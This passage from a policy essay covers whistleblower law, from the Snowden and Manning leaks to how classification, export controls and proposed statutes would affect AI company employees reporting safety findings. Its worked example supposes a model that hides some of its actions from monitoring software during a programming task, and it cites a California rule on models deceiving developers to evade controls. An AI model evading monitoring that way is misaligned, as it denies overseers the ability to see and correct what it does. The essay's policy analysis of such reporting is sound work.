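The committee was right that Snowden could have used the 1998 procedure, but its claim about protection was much weaker. Before the 2018 law, the reprisal rules that covered intelligence employees did not prohibit his employer from firing him for filing a complaint.

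Snowden also doubted that a complaint would achieve anything, and pointed to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had used internal channels before talking to the *Baltimore Sun*. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010. The case ended with a single misdemeanor, and the judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable". But the prosecution concerned classified material and Drake's contact with a reporter, so it is better evidence of the danger of leaking than of complaining internally.

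A better reason for doubt is that the intelligence committees already knew about the phone program, so a complaint from Snowden would have told them little new. Benkler recounts that two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned for years that the government's interpretation of the law would shock the public, but secrecy rules stopped them from saying why.

### What the leaks changed

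In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the phone program was unlawful. The Patriot Act let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court decided that this did not cover records of nearly everyone's calls. It did not rule on whether the program was constitutional. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval to request those linked to a specific search term. The agency stopped using the replacement system in 2019, and its legal authority lapsed the next year.

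Officials had initially defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped foil 54 terrorist plots. Under questioning in the Senate, according to Benkler, they could name at most one case that had depended on the phone program, that of Basaaly Moalin, a Somali immigrant who had sent $8,500 to the militant group al-Shabaab. In 2020 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the program had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld Moalin's conviction because the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. The judges added that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the program's importance to the case.

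The harm is harder to judge. The House committee said that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous damage, but the public version of its review omits most of the evidence for this. Some harm is still likely. A review group that Obama appointed concluded that one of the internet programs had helped prevent terrorism, and Benkler accepts that exposure may have made it less effective. The stories about break-ins to particular computers are the hardest to defend, since they revealed a fairly ordinary kind of spying and may have helped its targets avoid it.

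### When a leak might be justified

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that decisions about secrecy belong to elected officials and the people they appoint. In his view, leakers make these decisions without authority, often knowing only some of the relevant facts. He allows exceptions when a leak reveals clear wrongdoing on strong evidence, does not endanger the public disproportionately and is no larger than necessary. He also says leakers should give their names so that others can judge their motives.

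But the appointed overseers also work in secret. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, objects that giving them access to the secrets only adds another layer of people whom nobody can observe. The phone program supports this objection. The surveillance court approved it from 2006 but, Benkler writes, seems not to have considered whether it was constitutional until August 2013, after the leaks. A defender of Sagar could reply that leakers and editors are unelected too, and that publishing a secret can't be undone, unlike a bad ruling, which a higher court can reverse.

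Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, shares some of Sagar's unease and calls such leaks "political vigilantism". She thinks they can still be justified if they are suitably constrained and expose something the public ought to know and deliberate about. On this view, a justified leak does not have to reveal a crime. It could expose the NSA's work on encryption standards, which may have been legal but made the internet less safe for everyone. One objection is that the public could usefully debate almost any secret, including plans for next week's military raid. Delmas's demand for constraint partly answers this, since publishing those plans in advance would clearly be unconstrained. But leakers must still decide what counts as constrained, and Sagar objected to leaving such decisions to them.

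Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, treats Snowden as a civil disobedient who deserves clemency. But on the philosopher John Rawls's account, civil disobedients break the law openly and accept the punishment. Snowden gave his name but fled. The ethicist David DeCosse made this objection in a discussion summarized in Santa Clara University's *Conscience, Edward Snowden, and the Internet*, and added that Snowden had skipped the proper channels and used disproportionate means. Scheuerman replies that Snowden had no independent global legal system in which to defend his claims. Brownlee, in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, drops Rawls's requirement and asks only that the lawbreaking be constrained, conscientious and meant to communicate opposition. That would cover Snowden, but it gives up a useful test of sincerity. Manning does not fit Rawls's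 account well either, because she leaked anonymously and was caught, though she then faced trial and served years in prison.

### A defense for the courtroom

Benkler proposes a statute that would make the moral justification for a leak a legal defense. Defendants would have to show that they reasonably believed the leak exposed a substantial breach of law or a serious systemic failure, that they took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and that they used a channel likely to reach the public. The government could still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the leak caused specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed its benefits. Embarrassment over the wrongdoing would not count as harm.

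One objection is that judges are poorly placed to assess harm to intelligence work, and another is that employees might leak first and hope to find a justification later. Benkler replies that leaking would remain a crime and the defendant would bear the risk of being wrong. That would deter careless leakers, but it would not make judges better at weighing the harm. *The Public Interest Defense* describes a related proposal by law professor Heidi Kitrosser for courts to weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harms without simply deferring to the government.

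Benkler, who testified at Manning's trial about WikiLeaks, applied the test to both cases. He concluded that Manning would get only a lighter sentence, because most of the documents exposed no serious wrongdoing. The defense would have covered her if she had released only the evidence of serious wrongs. Snowden would mostly succeed, though not for the disclosures about computer break-ins taken alone. Both took documents in bulk, and they differ less in how carefully they selected them than in whom they trusted to select for them. Snowden relied on established newspapers. Manning relied on WikiLeaks, which worked with newspapers at first, but the full set of cables came out unredacted in 2011.

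The cases differ more clearly on unlawfulness. Benkler would treat a court ruling against the exposed practice, or a new law correcting it, as conclusive proof that disclosing it was in the public interest. After he wrote, the phone program met both tests, the first through *Clapper* and the second through the USA FREEDOM Act. Nothing comparable followed from most of Manning's cables. Considering unlawfulness also fits Scheuerman's later view, in *What Edward Snowden can teach theorists of conscientious law-breaking*, that lawbreakers need a legal claim as well as moral and political ones. But a person deciding whether to leak cannot rely on a ruling that comes two years later.

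Benkler's test does not require leakers to try official channels first, because he thinks an organization's internal checks can fail while insiders still believe they are working. The lack of this requirement would help Manning more than Snowden, because on paper she had better protection from reprisal. As a soldier, she was covered by a separate military whistleblower law, section 1034 of title 10, which DeVine describes. A stricter statute could require leakers to try official channels first, but only where those channels protect them from reprisal. Congress has shown little interest in any version of such a law. Even modest bills focused on protecting the press have made little progress, according to *The Public Interest Defense*.

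## What would change for AI company employees if their work became secret

### What is already secret

President Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order says that it authorizes no licensing or preclearance requirement.

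Agencies finished the framework for this voluntary testing by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House declined to publish it, although the order does not classify it. Axios' *Scoop* describes some of its contents, citing people briefed on meetings with the companies. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files. It limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires detailed logs of who uses it.

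The NSA has also intervened in research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Sources told Reuters that all three did (December 6, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*), though VandeHei was less sure that everyone had complied. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

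The order on the classified benchmark is in force, the testing framework is voluntary, and the clearance rule is only a proposal. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the testing may be less voluntary in practice than under the order's terms.

### How private research becomes restricted

The government cannot classify a company's discovery merely because it is dangerous. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it. It also forbids officials to classify information to hide a breach of law or avoid embarrassment. A company that tests its own model on its own computers can therefore usually publish the result. But if the NSA runs its classified benchmark on the same model and tells the company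 the score, the score is classified. An employee who learned of the same danger from both tests could safely discuss only the company's own test.

When private work becomes classified, it is usually through a contract. The company agrees to do classified work for an agency, the agency clears the staff who need access, and those staff sign the secrecy agreements described earlier. The company can refuse the contract, at least in principle.

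Export controls can be imposed without the company's consent, and they cover unclassified technology that the government has never owned. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. Such an order doesn't stop an American employee from reporting a danger to an American official. But explaining the technical details to a foreign colleague could become an offense, because the export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

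The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress a privately funded invention, but mainly when someone applies for a patent on it. AI companies keep many of their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, so much of their work would fall outside the act.

The most sweeping precedent is the law on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. No such rule exists for AI, and only Congress could create one.

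### One finding, four employees

Suppose a researcher finds that a model hides some of its actions from its monitoring software during a long programming task. Managers call the result a quirk of the test and close the report. The researcher disagrees and wants to escalate the finding.

Who pays for the work determines what the researcher can safely do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Contractor employees*, 2023) protects employees of defense contractors. Section 3234(c) of title 50 instead protects employees of intelligence contractors, and section 2302 of title 5 protects most federal employees. The table assumes that the finding is unclassified for the ordinary company employee and classified for the other three.

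| Researcher's position | Permitted recipients | Protection from reprisal | Who decides on a remedy | Criminal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company employee in California | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, a federal authority | SB 53, if the job involves managing the most serious safety risks | A state court | Low, though trade-secret and export laws can apply |
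| Cleared employee on a defense contract | Company investigators, contract officials and the Pentagon's inspector general, if cleared for the facts | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The Pentagon, then a federal court | Espionage Act, if the facts reach anyone unauthorized |
| Cleared employee on an intelligence contract | Supervisors, the agency, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees | 50 U.S.C. 3234(c) | The executive branch | The same |
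| Federal employee in a government AI project | An inspector general, the Special Counsel, an official the agency designates; Congress in limited cases | 5 U.S.C. 2302, if the project is outside the intelligence agencies | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court | The same |

An ordinary employee has a good case under SB 53. The act's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception significantly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If it doesn't, the employee can report a breach of the law without having to argue about how dangerous the model is.

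If the behavior appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, the researcher has to rely on SB 53's other ground, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer from another team who found the same behavior would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that this law protects only reports of illegality.

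If the work is on a defense contract, the researcher can still go to court. The Pentagon's inspector general investigates the reprisal complaint, and the Defense Department can order the company to reinstate the researcher. If the department refuses or takes more than 210 days, the researcher can sue the company before a jury. But under *Egan*, a jury cannot restore a security clearance. SB 53 may not help either, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

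Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016), works in much the same way for contractors to civilian agencies. It covers disclosures of gross mismanagement of a contract, breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Classified information* adds that the section gives no new right to disclose secrets. The statute lists members of Congress as recipients, but this doesn't permit the researcher to email one a classified test report.

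Both contractor laws have an exception for the intelligence community. In Justia's copy, section 4712 excludes a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or the employee discovered the facts while working for the agency. PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712* lists an intelligence exception in the 2026 text too, and section 4701 has a similar one. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so two researchers at the same company could make the same finding on Defense Department work and have quite different rights. The one working for the NSA would depend on the executive branch, while the other could sue.

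The researcher at the intelligence contractor can at least make protected disclosures to a broad list of recipients. The list in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* includes a supervisor at the company, so the report that the managers dismissed was already protected. The law also forbids the company to punish the researcher at an agency official's request, unless the official has the authority to issue an order that leaves the company no choice and issues one. Under that wording, the NSA could sometimes have a troublesome researcher removed without the company breaking the law.

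A federal employee would have the strongest protection on paper if the project sat in an ordinary department, such as the Department of Energy. The employee would lose that protection if the government put the project inside the NSA or moved its scientists into Schedule Policy/Career.

The NSA's cryptography proposal could produce researchers who don't quite fit any of these positions, because they would hold a clearance but work on no government contract. The federal contractor laws cover only employees of a government contractor, subcontractor or grantee. A company that merely follows the NSA's rules, or lets the agency test a model under the voluntary framework, is probably none of these, though this is an inference from the definitions and no court has ruled on it. If that inference is right, SB 53 would still restrain the company, but no federal reprisal law would clearly stop the government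 from revoking the researcher's clearance.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would close part of this gap. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not the employer has a government contract. It would protect reports of legal violations, of security lapses that could let someone steal a leading model, and of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. Someone punished for a report would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and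 double back pay.

The bill also voids any contract that waives these rights. Bullock and Arnold trace the interest in such a rule to May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, but no federal law clearly prevents another company from trying this.

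The bill never mentions classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", which probably covers giving secrets to a cleared official with a right to see them, but not to an uncleared regulator. It also has no exception for intelligence contractors. Read literally, it would let their employees seek a jury trial, which they cannot do today, although the government could try to block a trial by claiming that it would expose state secrets. Both points are inferences from the wording, and Congress could settle them with a sentence or two. Even then, the bill would restrain employers, not the agencies that grant clearances.

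The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's prospects are poor. In July 2026, PolicySoup's page on the bill still showed it in the Senate committee that had received it 14 months earlier, with no further activity. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

AI researchers doing secret work would most resemble intelligence officers in that few people could check their reports. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models for dangerous behavior. The NSA also decides which models are covered and wants to see code-breaking results first. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can evaluate models under a published law, whereas the American threshold depends on criteria that no outsider can see. If the framework's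 limits on access apply to the companies' own staff, fewer colleagues could confirm a finding, and the access logs would help identify whoever reported it.

AI researchers depend less on a clearance than NSA analysts do, so the analogy is weaker here, at least for now. Unlike an analyst, a researcher who loses a clearance can move to commercial work that doesn't require one. Fewer such jobs would exist if the government required clearances for the whole field, which Reuters notes it has rarely done in theoretical science.

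An intelligence officer usually complains about the government to the government, whereas an employee who reports that a private AI company has hidden a danger would be telling the government as an outsider, and it may well want to know. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the leaders of the White House's AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification of problems. A closed channel to officials could therefore work better for this kind of complaint than it does in the intelligence community.

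It would work much less well if officials had seen the danger and accepted it, perhaps because they wanted to use the model themselves. The company would have sales to protect and the agency would have a useful tool, so neither would gain from reconsidering the decision. RUSI adds that companies have commercial reasons to stay close to the security agencies, since giving the government early access can help them win contracts.

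Jay Clayton is Director of National Intelligence, a post with a role in urgent-concern complaints, and also chairs the AI task force. A contractor employee who believed that the task force had ignored evidence of a dangerous model could therefore need Clayton's guidance before describing that evidence to a committee. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard stalled over the same kind of guidance, though nothing suggests that Clayton has obstructed a complaint about the task force.

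The comparison also fails for inspectors general, who oversee agencies and have no counterpart at Anthropic or OpenAI. The NSA's inspector general can investigate whether the NSA used a model carelessly, and the Pentagon's can examine a defense contract, but neither supervises a company's decision to sell the same model to the public.

Finally, intelligence complaints usually concern something that has already happened, such as a phone call or a withheld report. The researcher in the example can prove that the model hid its actions, but can only forecast the serious harm that it or a successor might do with more freedom. Such a forecast may fail the *Chambers* test. Bullock and Arnold expect the same limit to apply to the federal bill, so that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

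### Proposed remedies

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the extreme case in which the government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It proposes a dissent channel, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a three-person panel reviews technical objections. The panelists should have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal.

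This would help the researcher in the example more than most reprisal laws, because someone able to understand the test would have to decide whether the managers were right to dismiss the finding. The surrogate would hide the researcher's identity less well in a secret project, where perhaps five people have seen the result and the logs record all of them. The panel would also belong to the project it was judging, although Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, to make the largest decisions. The Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether existing law protects people who use dissent channels, so Congress would need to protect them explicitly.

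For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that has carried warnings of national security threats to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why the Gabbard complaint took so long to reach Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests widening the test of a substantial and specific danger. The employee would need only a "reasonable belief" that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the hidden-actions finding even if nobody could say when harm might follow. But almost any warning about a powerful model might reduce the risk slightly, so the test could protect someone who simply thinks the project should stop. That is tolerable if the disclosure goes to a cleared inspector or a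 congressional committee, who can read a weak report and set it aside, but it would be much harder to defend if the disclosure goes to the press.

Another proposal is a dedicated government office for AI whistleblowers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, a fifth of them in intelligence. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and about half suffered career damage. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of well-known ones, so the sample leaves out people who stayed silent and most of those whose reports went nowhere. The figures therefore don't measure the risk for whistleblowers in general.

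Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organization, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. Beri and Baker cite other research that found the same pattern, so it probably isn't just a result of studying famous cases. An ordinary company employee who takes a dismissed report outside may lose their job, but if the report contains classified information, sharing it can also be a crime unless the outsider is authorized to receive it. A secret AI program therefore needs an authorized outsider to receive reports more than an ordinary company does.

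An AI whistleblower office could fill that role, but only if its staff had clearances and secure premises, which Beri and Baker do not mention in their ten recommendations. Some of the recommendations would also be less effective in secret work. Beri and Baker propose paying whistleblowers a share of a company's penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, but a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty to share. Anonymous reporting, like a surrogate, would protect fewer people, and for the same reason. The advice service they suggest looks more useful, because an employee can't simply describe classified information to a private lawyer and ask whether it is safe to report.
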